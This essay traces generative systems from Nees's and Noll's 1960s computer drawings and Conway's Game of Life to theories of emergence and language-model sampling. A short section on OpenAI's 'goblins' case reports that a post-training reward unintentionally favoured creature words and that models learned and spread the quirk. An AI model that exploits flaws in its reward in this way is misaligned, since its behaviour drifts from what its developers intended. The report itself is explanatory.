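# Emergence and surprise in generative systems, from early algorithmic art to language agents

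## Generative systems and the control their designers have

A generative system is a procedure that someone designs and starts, and that then produces results without moment-to-moment steering. Examples include drawing programs that use random numbers, simulations in which artificial creatures evolve, and AI models that write text and carry out tasks on a computer. People who build these systems regularly get results they did not foresee. Artists have often wanted such surprises and engineers usually have not, but both have tried to work out where the surprises come from.

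John Horton Conway, a mathematician at Cambridge, designed the Game of Life but was wrong about how its patterns could grow. The game, which Gardner (1970) introduced to the public in *The Game of Life, Part I*, is simple enough to play on a checkerboard. Each cell in a grid is either live or empty. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, any other live cell dies, and an empty cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Conway experimented for a long time before settling on these rules because he wanted behaviour that was interesting and hard to predict. He conjectured that no finite pattern could grow forever, and he offered $50 for a proof or disproof. In November 1970, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the money. One of them, R. William Gosper, had found a "glider gun", a pattern that grows without end by sending out a small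 moving shape of five live cells every 30 steps.

Conway wrote all the rules, and they leave nothing to chance, but he still guessed wrong about what they allowed. How can someone completely specify how a system works without knowing what it will do, and what does the designer control in that case?

### What counts as generative

The most widely cited definition comes from the artist Philip Galanter. His 2003 paper *What is Generative Art?* proposes that generative art is any art practice in which the artist uses a system that is "set into motion with some degree of autonomy" and that contributes to or produces the finished work. The system can be a computer program, a machine, a set of rules in ordinary language or some other procedure. The artist must give up some or all control once the system starts. The definition also works outside art, and Conway's grid fits it as well as a drawing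 program does.

Some critics objected to the term "autonomy" on the grounds that every machine depends on people to keep it going, and others on the grounds that real autonomy requires free will and consciousness. Galanter (2016) replied in *Generative Art Theory* that he meant the word in a much weaker sense, taken from robotics. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it finds its way with its own sensors and without remote control, and they don't imply that it has a mind. Similarly, a generative system is autonomous because it doesn't need the artist to make decisions while it runs.

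Galanter counts a work as generative only if a rule or procedure determines some of what the artist would otherwise choose. Josef Albers painted colour studies that contained only concentric rectangles, and Piero Manzoni made paintings that were entirely white. Galanter counts neither as generative, because the rule only narrowed the choices and the painter still made them, stroke by stroke. Sol LeWitt's *Incomplete Open Cubes* (1974) does qualify, because it works through combinations of a cube's edges in an order set by a combinatorial rule. John Cage's chance operations also qualify, since he selected sounds by a random procedure and accepted what it produced.

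Galanter counts written instructions as generative if someone could translate them into computer code without ambiguity, which is a good working test. By that test, a craftsman who lays a checkerboard floor by hand is running a generative system, since the procedure determines where every tile goes. A checkerboard floor surprises nobody, so a system can be generative without being surprising, and the definition alone cannot explain why some generative systems surprise people.

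McCormack, Bown and colleagues (2012), in *Ten Questions Concerning Generative Computer Art*, complain that definitions of this kind classify a method and explain little about the art or the reasons for making it. That seems right for art theory, but the method is what matters for a question about control.

The practice is far older than the term:

- 1757: Philip Kirnberger brings out a musical game in which players throw dice to assemble a piece.
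- 1805: Joseph Marie Jacquard builds a loom that reads its pattern from punched cards, a method that Charles Babbage later adapts in his attempt to build a computer.
- 1950s: John von Neumann proves that a pattern in a grid of cells can make a copy of itself.
- 1957: Four researchers extract statistics from existing musical scores and use them to generate new ones.
- 1965: Artists and engineers exhibit computer drawings in Germany and then in New York, as Noll (1994), in *The Beginnings of Computer Art in the United States*, recalls.
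- 1970: Gardner publishes Conway's Game of Life.

### Where the designer can intervene

McCormack and colleagues put control on a single scale, on which the human's control shrinks as the computer's role grows from tool to assistant to collaborator, and perhaps one day to artist. This is fair as a broad trend, but it leaves out that a designer can control one part of a system tightly and another part loosely. It helps to ask exactly what the designer fixed.

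The rules determine what happens at each step, and the starting state determines what they act on. Conway set the rules of Life, but each player chooses the starting pattern. Gosper found his glider gun by exploring patterns without changing Conway's rules.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the rules, such as the length of a line or the angle of a branch. Gachadoat and Lagarde (2025) observe in *ParamExplorer* that a typical algorithm for generative art may have dozens of them, and that the attractive pictures lie in small, scattered regions of the possible combinations. The artist therefore has full control over the numbers but little idea which to choose. Gachadoat, who is a generative artist, and Lagarde wrote software that searches the combinations, guided by a person's reactions or an automatic score.

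Most programs get their randomness from a pseudo-random generator, which uses arithmetic to turn a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same series, so a designer who keeps the seed can repeat a run exactly. The United States Copyright Office once refused to register a picture by A. Michael Noll, who made computer pictures at Bell Laboratories in the 1960s, because it considered randomness unacceptable. It relented after he explained that the numbers only looked random to people and that the algorithm behind them was entirely mathematical. Choosing a seed determines the picture, but the designer cannot tell from the seed what the picture will look like.

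The Game of Life has no goal, but in many other systems the designer writes a score or reward, and a search or training procedure keeps whatever scores well. The designer decides what counts as success and gives up control over how the system achieves it. The designer also decides which actions the system can take. A cell in the Game of Life can only be live or empty, whereas a program with a web browser and access to files can do far more things than its designer could list.

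The designer's last chance to intervene is after the run, when they can keep or discard the result. Noll plotted randomly placed lines and then picked the density and proportions he found most pleasing. Selection works well for drawings because a rejected drawing does no harm, but it is much less useful when a program has already acted, for example by sending an email.

### How a language model produces text

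A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Tokens for Claude, the model of the AI company Anthropic, average about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. To write a reply, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

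The rules behind these probabilities lie in a huge set of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, which have little in common with the few dozen dials of a drawing program. Nobody writes these rules by hand, because training sets the numbers. In the initial stage, a procedure runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts the numbers so that the model predicts the next token better. The model then continues text well but is not especially good at answering questions or following instructions, so developers add post-training, which shapes how it responds and acts. In one common method, people rank alternative answers and the training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they preferred.

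Machine learning changes how designers control a system's rules. Conway wrote the rules of the Game of Life directly and could recite them. The developers of a language model write the training procedure and choose the text and the rewards, and training then produces the rules the model works by. *Samila* (2025), a paper on a generative-art program, describes this change for machine-made images, where the artist designs the training and the prompts, and the model generates images from what it has learned.

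One setting does act directly on the choice of each token. The model gives every candidate token i a score z_i. The program converts the scores into probabilities with a standard formula, which appears for example in *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026):

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over all the candidates, and T is the temperature. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so A has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. Lowering T widens the gaps between the scores before the exponential is applied, and raising T narrows those gaps.

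| Temperature | Token A (score 2) | Token B (score 1) | Token C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 1.) Changing T changes how far apart the candidates' probabilities are, but never their order. The effect builds up over a longer text. If ten tokens in a row had these same scores, the program would take the top one all ten times in about 24% of runs at T = 0.5, 1.7% at T = 1, and 0.1% at T = 2.

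As T approaches 0, the program takes the top token every time, which in theory makes the output repeatable. In practice, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic's service rejects any temperature other than the default, and the company recommends guiding the model with written instructions instead. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no such settings either, according to a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* that users of OpenAI's developer forum tested against the service. For these models, the company that runs the model now has this control, rather than the person who builds a product with it.

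A language agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads text describing its situation and chooses an action, such as a web search or a command to run. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or some limit stops it. Whoever sets up the agent writes its instructions and decides which tools it may use. On Anthropic's service, they can also add or remove tools partway through a conversation.

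### OpenAI's goblins

These newer controls also surprised OpenAI. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how its models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. When the problem grew worse in later models, staff traced much of it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

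During post-training, OpenAI used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked, the reward unintentionally scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The words also appeared in answers when the Nerdy style was switched off. According to OpenAI, training spread the habit, partly because the company reused its models' output as training data.

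The evidence about the reward is fairly direct, since staff compared scores on the same problems. The explanation of the spread is more of an inference. It is consistent with mentions rising at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI does not report a training run in which it changed only the reward.

To correct the habit, OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex, its coding tool. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppressed the habit but did not remove it from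 the model. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the creature references back.

### Surprise, unpredictability, novelty and error

Surprise is a mismatch between what an observer expected and what the system did, so the same event can surprise one person and not another. An outcome is unpredictable if there is no available way to know it in advance, but it need not surprise anyone, as when a fair die comes up four. Novelty is difference from what already existed, whether or not anyone expected it. An error is a system's failure to do what its designer intended.

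More randomness does not reliably produce more novelty if the result also has to be good. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) describes a test of OLMo-7B, a small language model, on 250 prompts for stories, poems and practical problem-solving. The researchers raised the temperature in steps from 0.5 to 2.0. Novelty, scored on both originality and quality, rose at first as the model's wording became rarer and less memorized. Past some point, quality fell so far that novelty fell too. The best temperature differed by task.

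In the summer of 1962, a programming mistake turned a plot of Elwyn Berlekamp's data into a tangle of stray lines. Berlekamp showed it to Noll, his office mate at Bell Laboratories, and the two joked that he had made abstract computer art by accident. The plot was useless to Berlekamp, but Noll decided to produce such art on purpose and began to write programs that combined straight lines with random numbers.

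## Random numbers within fixed rules in the computer drawings of the 1960s

Noll was one of three people who began, without knowing of one another, to make pictures from straight lines and random numbers in the early 1960s. Georg Nees worked for the engineering company Siemens in Erlangen, and Frieder Nake was at the University of Stuttgart. All three exhibited in 1965:

- 5–19 February: Nees, in Stuttgart, at the invitation of the philosopher Max Bense.
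- 6–24 April: Noll, at the Howard Wise Gallery in New York, alongside dot patterns that his colleague Béla Julesz had made for experiments on vision.
- 5–26 November: Nake, at a bookshop and gallery in Stuttgart, alongside Nees's drawings.

These shows usually count as the start of computer art, but Nake notes in *Construction and Intuition* (2012) that Joan Shogren appears to have exhibited computer drawings at San Jose State University in May 1963.

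In *projekte generativer ästhetik*, a short essay for the booklet that accompanied Nees's show, Bense proposed a "generative aesthetics", a body of rules and operations that people could deliberately apply to simple elements to produce aesthetic arrangements. He compared it to generative grammar, which describes a language through rules that generate its sentences. In a longer English version of 1971, he described the method as combining a plan, which makes the work constructible, with chance, which makes it unpredictable.

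At the opening, an artist asked Nees whether his machine could draw the way an artist does. Nees said it could, if the artist told him precisely how he drew. Several professors from the art academy walked out, some slamming doors, while Bense tried to calm them by saying that this was "only artificial art". Nake, who was there, tells the story in *The Semiotic Engine*. Nees's answer was also a fair description of his own drawings. Everything the pen did came from either an explicit instruction or a random number, so each part of a drawing can be traced to one or the other.

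### Nees's polygons

*23-Ecke* ("polygons with 23 corners"), which Nees made in 1964, is a grid of small tangled figures. The program draws each one as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point inside a small square cell.
2. Draw a horizontal line of random length, to the left or right.
3. Draw a vertical line of random length, up or down.
4. Keep alternating until there are 22 lines.
5. Join the last point to the first with a straight line, which is normally oblique.

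The program then moves to the next cell and starts again. The version in Bense's booklet has 266 figures, in 19 rows of 14. Nees's original had 280, but Bense crossed out one row and Nees's name on the printer's draft, according to *23 ecke* (2024), a programmer's account of recreating the picture.

Each of the 22 lines can go in one of two directions, so a figure has 2^22 = 4,194,304 possible sequences of directions, without counting differences in line length. Nake thinks it would probably take thousands of years for a polygon to be nearly the same as an earlier one.

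The sequences are not equally likely, however. Nees's written instructions describe the direction as a separate random choice, but the code that reproduces the drawing picks a random coordinate within the cell, and the direction depends on whether that coordinate is larger or smaller than the previous one. A line that has just gone right has probably ended in the right half of the cell, so the next horizontal line will probably go left. With independent coordinates, two consecutive horizontal lines both go right one time in six, compared with one time in four if coin flips decided the directions. The figures therefore tend to double back on themselves, although no instruction requires this.

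Nake thinks the oblique line adds a lot to the picture because it departs from the right angles everywhere else, and he calls this departure a surprise. But the program puts an oblique line in every figure, so its presence is predictable even though its slope and length are random.

### How disorder grows in *Schotter*

Nees's best-known drawing, *Schotter* ("gravel"), dates from 1968. It has 22 rows of 12 squares. The squares at the top form a neat grid, and those at the bottom are tilted and scattered.

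The original code, which the same programmer translated in *Schotter* (2024), contains a counter, i, that starts at 0 and goes up by one after each square. Every square has sides 10 units long. The program shifts it horizontally and vertically by random amounts between −5i/264 and +5i/264 units, and rotates it by a random angle between −45i/264 and +45i/264 degrees. The limits therefore grow with every square and not just with every row:

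| Squares already drawn | Largest shift, as a share of a side | Largest rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0° |
| 66 | 12.5% | 11° |
| 132 | 25% | 22.5° |
| 198 | 37.5% | 34° |
| 263 | 49.8% | 45° |

The program uses three random numbers for every square, from the tidy top to the chaotic bottom, two for the shift and one for the rotation. The increase in disorder comes entirely from the multiplier i/264. Nees designed that increase and left only the shift and rotation of each square to chance.

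People who recreate the drawing find out how much its appearance depends on such details. A widely copied online tutorial uses one random number for both the shift and the rotation of a square, whereas Nees used separate ones. A programmer who began with the tutorial's version saw that it looked wrong, partly because the disorder increased too slowly.

### Choosing the odds

A probability distribution specifies how likely each possible value of a random number is. Under a uniform distribution, every value in a range is equally likely. Under a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, values near the middle are common and extreme ones are rare. An artist who picks a distribution does not pick any particular line, but does decide what kinds of line will be common. (The temperature of a language model works in a similar way.)

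Noll's *Gaussian-Quadratic* is a single jagged line through 100 points. The horizontal position of each point comes from a Gaussian distribution, which crowds the line towards a vertical band in the middle. The vertical positions follow a fixed rule, so half the coordinates of this apparently random line involve no chance. IASLonline's *History of Computer Art* gives the height of point number n as n² + 5n, which produces 6, 14, 24 and so on. Points that would run off the top wrap around to the bottom.

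Nake's early polygons follow the same scheme, with one distribution for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical. He says that experience or intuition goes into choosing the distributions, and that they simulated the artist's intuition in a naive way. His 1966 program *Walk-Through-Raster* fills a grid with signs such as a vertical line, a horizontal line or a blank. The odds of each sign depend on the previous sign, which gives the program what Nake called a short memory.

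Vera Molnár, a Hungarian-born painter in Paris, turned to random numbers after trying to make random arrangements by hand and finding that she kept falling into repetitions, clusters and trends. Before she gained access to a computer in 1968, she wrote exact rules for an imaginary one and carried them out herself. For her series *(Des)ordres* (1974), she started from a five-by-five grid of concentric squares, gradually removed some of the squares, and then added further disorder that imitated a hand-drawn line, according to the Toledo Museum of Art's *(Des)ordres*. In an interview quoted in Arterritory's *99. Visiting Vera Molnar*, she said she wanted "to put surprise in monotony and symmetry". Her surprises depended on the regular grid as much as on the random numbers, because a small irregularity only stands out if the viewer has already seen the pattern it breaks.

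Molnár also used chance to widen her options before she chose the results that interested her, as Goodchild describes in *Early Computer Art in the 50’s & 60’s*. Nees sometimes accepted results that came from neither his plan nor his random numbers. He said his tangle of arcs, *Locken* ("curls"), owed its form to "a fairly serious programming error". He had meant it to be simpler, and he had to stop the program by hand.

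### Random numbers that repeat exactly

Nees explained his random number generator in his 1969 thesis with numbers small enough to check by hand. Take the last number, multiply it by 5, and subtract 512, 256 and 128 as needed until the result is below 128. Starting from 127:

- 127 × 5 = 635, and 635 − 512 = 123
- 123 × 5 = 615, and 615 − 512 = 103
- 103 × 5 = 515, and 515 − 512 = 3
- 3 × 5 = 15
- 15 × 5 = 75

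The series repeats after 32 numbers, which is far too soon for a drawing. For his pictures, Nees replaced 128 with 2^31 (about 2.1 billion), so the series ran for more than 500 million numbers before repeating.

He wanted the generator to contribute only pure chance to a picture, and he recommended using several generators in one drawing to make regularities less likely. *23-Ecke* shows how a single generator can produce them. The programmer found that the same generator had supplied both the horizontal and the vertical coordinates, so each coordinate is five times the one before, minus a whole number of cell widths. As a result, all 23 corners of every polygon lie on the same ten slanted lines within its cell. Viewers cannot see this regularity, and Nees probably did not intend it.

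A machine can exactly repeat a drawing made with a random number generator, though Bense believed it could not. In the second part of *Schotter* (2024), the programmer marked the squares in the print that had clearly moved or turned to the left or right, and wrote software to test about a billion seeds against the marks. The seeds 1922110153, for the shifts, and 1769133315, for the rotations, reproduce the picture exactly. The search for the seed of *23-Ecke* used the slopes and sizes of the oblique lines. It failed until the programmer guessed that Nees had used a limit of 2^30 in 1964 instead of 2^31, after which the seed 314748365 reproduced the whole drawing.

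The seed, a single number, determines all 6,720 coordinates in the drawing, 24 for each of its 280 polygons. Nees could not predict the drawing before the first run, but after that anyone with the program and the seed could predict it perfectly.

### The class of possible drawings

When a program can produce many drawings, it is unclear which of them is the artwork. Nake argues that the art lies in the infinite class of works the program can generate, and that each sheet of paper only represents that class. The programmer describes how to draw any line of a certain kind instead of drawing one particular line by hand, which Nake calls "art from a distance".

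On an actual computer, the class of possible drawings is finite. The generator behind *23-Ecke* has a limit of 2^30, or at most about 1.07 billion starting numbers, so the program can make at most that many drawings if each drawing starts from a single seed. Two polygons alone have 2^44, or about 17.6 trillion, possible combinations of directions, so the program can produce only a tiny fraction of the pictures that Nees's instructions seem to permit.

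Nake's view fits the way these artists worked, because they designed rules and probabilities rather than individual lines. It fits less well with how they treated the results. Noll and Molnár chose among theirs, and Nees kept the picture produced by an error, so they evidently cared about particular pictures. In *Information Aesthetics* (2012), Nake concedes that saying the individual pieces are not interesting by themselves may stretch the argument to its limit.

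### Improbability and surprise

Any particular *23-Ecke* polygon is extremely improbable, but it would startle few people. Information theory, the mathematical theory of communication founded by Claude Shannon, measures improbability as surprisal. An event with probability p has a surprisal of −log2 p bits. Heads on a fair coin has a probability of 1/2 and so a surprisal of 1 bit, while an event with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

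If a fair coin is flipped 20 times, every specific sequence has a probability of 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, and therefore a surprisal of exactly 20 bits. Twenty heads in a row has the same surprisal as a jumble such as HTTHTHHHTTHTHTTTHHTH, but most people would be astonished only by the twenty heads. Surprisal therefore does not measure people's astonishment.

Theorists close to Bense ran into this difficulty when they tried to measure the aesthetic qualities of art with Shannon's formula. The mathematician Helmar Frank defined the surprise of a sign as its surprisal divided by the average surprisal of the signs in the work. This sensibly gives a rare sign in a monotonous piece a high score. Frank also proposed replacing the objective probabilities with subjective ones, which express what an observer expects. Nake's main criticism of the whole approach is that Shannon's average describes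 a source that keeps sending messages, not any single message.

Bayesian surprise takes the observer's expectations further. It measures how much an event changes what somebody believes. Suppose that an observer is considering several hypotheses, and gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h) before seeing the data D and P(h|D) afterwards. Then:

Bayesian surprise = Σ_h P(h|D) × log2 [P(h|D) / P(h)]

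The sum runs over all the hypotheses, and the result is zero if the data change nothing.

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the coin has two heads, and otherwise takes it to be fair. A fair coin gives twenty heads about once in a million tries, while a two-headed coin always does. After twenty heads, the probability of a two-headed coin rises from 0.1% to 99.9%, and the Bayesian surprise is about 9.9 bits. The jumble contains tails, so it rules out a two-headed coin, which the observer already thought unlikely. Its Bayesian surprise is only about 0.001 bits, even though the two sequences have the same surprisal.

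The measure depends on the observer, as it should. Someone who already knew that the coin had two heads would learn nothing from seeing it land heads twenty times. One weakness is that the observer must list the hypotheses in advance, so the measure gives no figure for a possibility the observer never thought of.

A viewer who has looked at a few dozen of Nees's polygons has a good idea of what the program does. The next polygon will have an improbable sequence of directions, one the viewer has almost certainly never seen, but it will not be surprising because it will change that idea very little.

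### A Mondrian and a computer picture

Noll tested how people's expectations affected their judgement of a random picture. In 1964 he programmed a picture to resemble Piet Mondrian's *Composition With Lines* (1917), a roughly circular field of short black vertical and horizontal bars. The program placed bars uniformly at random within a circle of radius 450 units. Each bar was equally likely to be vertical or horizontal, with a random length of 10 to 60 points and a random width of 7 to 10 lines. The program shortened bars near the top, as Mondrian had done, and Noll adjusted the settings by trial and error until the two pictures looked similar overall.

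In *Human or Machine*, Noll (1966) showed both pictures to 100 people, all but two of them Bell Laboratories employees. He used photocopies so that print quality would not reveal which picture came from the computer. Half of the participants first said which picture they preferred, and the other half first said which one they thought the computer had made. He also varied which picture was labeled A.

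| Group | People | Preferred the computer picture | Identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 59% | 28% |
| Technical staff | 69 | 59% | 35% |
| Non-technical staff | 31 | 58% | 13% |
| People who liked abstract art | 34 | 76% | 26% |

Only 28% of people identified the computer's picture correctly, and the other 72% took the Mondrian for the computer's work. People who were guessing would have been right about half the time, so the result is much too lopsided to be luck. They evidently saw a difference between the pictures and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Mondrian had placed his bars with care, and his picture was the more orderly one. According to Noll, non-technical participants in particular expected a computer to produce something orderly and associated randomness with human creativity.

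The preference for the computer picture is less certain. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, it would have received 59 or more votes about 4.4% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but counting equally large majorities for the Mondrian raises the figure to about 9%.

Noll's comparison of technical and non-technical staff also contains a mistake. He reports a chi-square statistic of 149.8. This statistic measures how strongly two classifications are related, and for a two-by-two table it cannot exceed the number of people, here 100. His percentages imply that 24 of 69 technical staff and 4 of 31 others were right, which gives a value of about 4 or 5, depending on the method. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly 2% to 4% of such samples, so the difference is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than Noll thought.

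Noll used one painting, one random picture and participants with little or no artistic training, and he cautioned that artists might have responded differently. In 2023 he called the experiment "a crude Turing test of machine intelligence" (quoted in HOLO's *Computer Art Pioneer A. Michael Noll Strikes Back at Critic*, 2023). That seems generous, since a person wrote the program and tuned it to look like a Mondrian. The experiment is better evidence about the participants' assumptions, because a picture made with random numbers was enough to show that many of them had a wrong idea of what computers do.

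### Whether randomness alone produces emergence

Emergence is, roughly, the appearance of large-scale patterns that are not specified in the description of the parts. Random numbers alone do not produce it. If a program scatters dots evenly at random over a page, it produces a grey field with a few accidental clumps, and a new seed puts the clumps somewhere else. Patterns that persist when the seed changes must come from something other than the seed.

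In *Schotter*, the pattern that survives is the slide from order into disorder, which Nees wrote into the formula. The polygons of *23-Ecke* are a slightly better candidate for emergence, because the instructions don't mention their tendency to double back. But this tendency follows from picking coordinates inside a closed cell, and a short calculation can predict it. Some of the drawings Nees made between 1965 and 1968 are better candidates still. He let their polygons extend beyond their cells and overlap, and the picture as a whole has dense zones and dominant directions that run across several cells.

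Even there, no polygon influences how the program draws its neighbours. Nake's *Walk-Through-Raster* has a little of this kind of influence, since each sign changes the odds for the next. In Conway's Game of Life, every cell affects the eight cells around it at every step, and those rules produced Gosper's glider gun without any random numbers.

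## What counts as emergence

People who study systems like the Game of Life usually call the glider gun an example of emergence, but they do not agree on what the word means. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review of fields from physics to sociology, reports no consensus on how to define emergence or why it matters. *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2021) reports a similar lack of agreement in artificial life, whose researchers build lifelike systems from software, robots or chemicals. It adds that life and intelligence have no agreed definitions either, and that science has advanced without them.

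Whether emergence can explain surprise depends on the definition. Some definitions treat emergence as a fact about the system, so it could be a reason why the system surprises people. Others make an observer's surprise part of what emergence means, so calling a system's behaviour emergent doesn't explain why it surprised people.

### The origin of the word

In the mid-nineteenth century, the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that the combined effect of several causes is often, but not always, the sum of their separate effects. If one rope pulls a boat east with a force of 3 units and another pulls it north with a force of 4, anyone who knows the two forces can work out that the combined pull is 5 units towards the north-east. Mill called this principle the composition of causes, and he thought that some laws of chemistry and physiology broke it. *Self-organization and novelty*, by Soler-Adillon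 and Penny, recounts how George Henry Lewes later named the two kinds of effect "resultant" and "emergent".

A group of British philosophers then built a theory of nature on the idea. C. D. Broad gave its most developed version in 1925, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Emergent Properties*. For Broad, a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other arrangements. The movement faded partly because of the arrival of quantum mechanics. Scientists took up the word again later in the century in research on self-organisation, chaos and artificial life.

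### A flock, a glider and a polygon

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. One case is a flock of simulated birds that Craig Reynolds programmed in 1987. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) describes three rules that each bird follows: steer to avoid crowding its neighbours, towards their average heading, and towards their average position. When it meets an obstacle, the flock parts smoothly, flows around it and reunites.

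Another is the glider, the shape of five live cells that Gosper's gun sends out. Conway's rules change it like this (# is a live cell):

```
Step 0   Step 1   Step 2   Step 3   Step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

At the first step, for example, the top cell has only one live neighbour and dies, while the empty cell to its lower left has three and comes alive. By step 4 the original shape is back, one cell further down and one cell further right. The cells only switch on and off in place, but anyone watching sees an object travelling diagonally.

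The last case is one of the random polygons in Nees's *23-Ecke*.

### Properties that the parts lack

McKenzie's definition is the broadest, and counts a property of a system as emergent if the individual parts do not have it. A piece of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not, so shininess is emergent. Mass is not emergent, because the mass of the whole is the sum of the masses of the parts.

All three cases qualify because a single bird cannot part and reunite, a single cell cannot travel, and a single line has no corners. McKenzie suggests using geometry, where lines combine into shapes, to explain emergence to non-scientists.

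The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this "nominal" emergence, and in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* he regards the notion's breadth as its greatest weakness. A circle has a shape that its individual points lack, so being a circle is nominally emergent. But anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can deduce that they form a circle, so in Lewes's terms the shape is resultant rather than emergent.

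McKenzie also mentions a stricter alternative, under which a property is emergent if it disappears when the states of the parts are assigned at random. This separates the cases better, because giving every bird a random position and heading destroys the flock, while redrawing all the random numbers in a Nees polygon produces another Nees polygon.

### Strong emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He had earlier listed a very similar definition as unsatisfactory in *Thoughts on emergence* (1990), under the heading of emergence as "inexplicable" and "magical".

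Some philosophers argue that emergence also involves downward causation. On Timothy O'Connor's account, an emergent property depends on the properties of the parts but also directly influences how the parts behave, in a way the parts' own powers do not account for. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, accepts that downward causation is logically possible but calls it "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, most about 25 years old, as evidence that science needs it. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, is more sympathetic. She argues that strong emergence is viable in principle, though incompatible with the view that everything is physical, and treats whether anything is actually strongly emergent as a separate question. The most commonly proposed example is consciousness.

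None of the three cases comes close to needing an extra law. Conway's rules cover all 2^9 = 512 possible states of a cell and its eight neighbours, which leaves no room for a separate law about gliders. The programs for the flock and the polygon also determine every step.

### Weak emergence

Bedau proposed weak emergence as a notion that scientists could use without such commitments. He starts with a system made of small parts, a rule for how the parts change, and a large-scale state that consists only of the states of the parts. The large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule one step at a time. The external conditions include the starting state, anything that enters from outside, and the outcome of every chance event, so a system with random numbers can also be weakly emergent.

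Bedau compares Life with a simpler game, "Spreading Life", in which an empty cell comes alive if it has a live neighbour and no cell ever dies. A single live cell grows into a square that extends by one cell on every side at each step. After n steps, the square has (2n + 1)² live cells, or 4,004,001 after 1,000 steps. The formula makes the simulation unnecessary, so nothing about the square is weakly emergent.

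In Conway's game, a pattern of five cells called the R pentomino churns irregularly, scattering debris and throwing off gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and Bedau counts this halt as weakly emergent. (Stephen Wolfram's term for processes without such a shortcut is "computationally irreducible".)

The same five-celled glider can be weakly emergent in one run and not in another. On an otherwise empty grid, working out four steps by hand is enough to predict its position at any later step, because it moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Predicting whether a random scatter of live cells will form a glider is harder. Of the two scatters Bedau shows, one has produced a glider by step 26 and the other has produced none by step 115. He knows of no general way to tell such scatters apart without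 running them. Weak emergence is therefore a property of a particular outcome from a particular start.

The flock probably qualifies, since there seems to be no formula for the exact paths of many birds that keep reacting to one another. The polygon does not, even though it looks much messier than a glider, because each number from Nees's generator can be found without the earlier ones. The nth number is the remainder when 5^n times the seed is divided by 2^30. By repeated squaring, a person could reach the last of the drawing's 6,720 coordinates with 16 multiplications, and could draw the last polygon without drawing any of the others.

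Critics object that weak emergence is only a fact about human knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports one description of it as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the small scale and the large. Bedau answers that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut for deriving the R pentomino's halt, this would show that the halt had never been weakly emergent. If no shortcut exists, even an imaginary calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

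This answer seems right about the definition, but nobody can check every possible derivation. In practice, most claims of weak emergence therefore rest on a failure to find a shortcut, and a later discovery could overturn them. Bedau also concedes that there is no sharp line between weakly emergent and resultant properties. Some properties have a shortcut in principle but still need a simulation in practice.

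Chalmers instead calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles of the lower level. His definition depends on what somebody expects, which Bedau deliberately left out of his own definition.

### Self-organisation

Soler-Adillon and Penny define self-organisation as a process in which local interactions among agents produce an organised pattern at the level of the group, without any agent or subgroup directing it. The agents can be molecules, animals or parts of a robot. Some researchers use "self-organisation" and "emergence" interchangeably.

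The flock fits well, since every bird reacts only to those nearby and none leads. A glider that forms from a random scatter of cells also fits well. If a player places the five cells by hand, local interactions keep the glider going, but the player organised it. Each line of a polygon starts where the last one ended, but the lines do not otherwise respond to one another.

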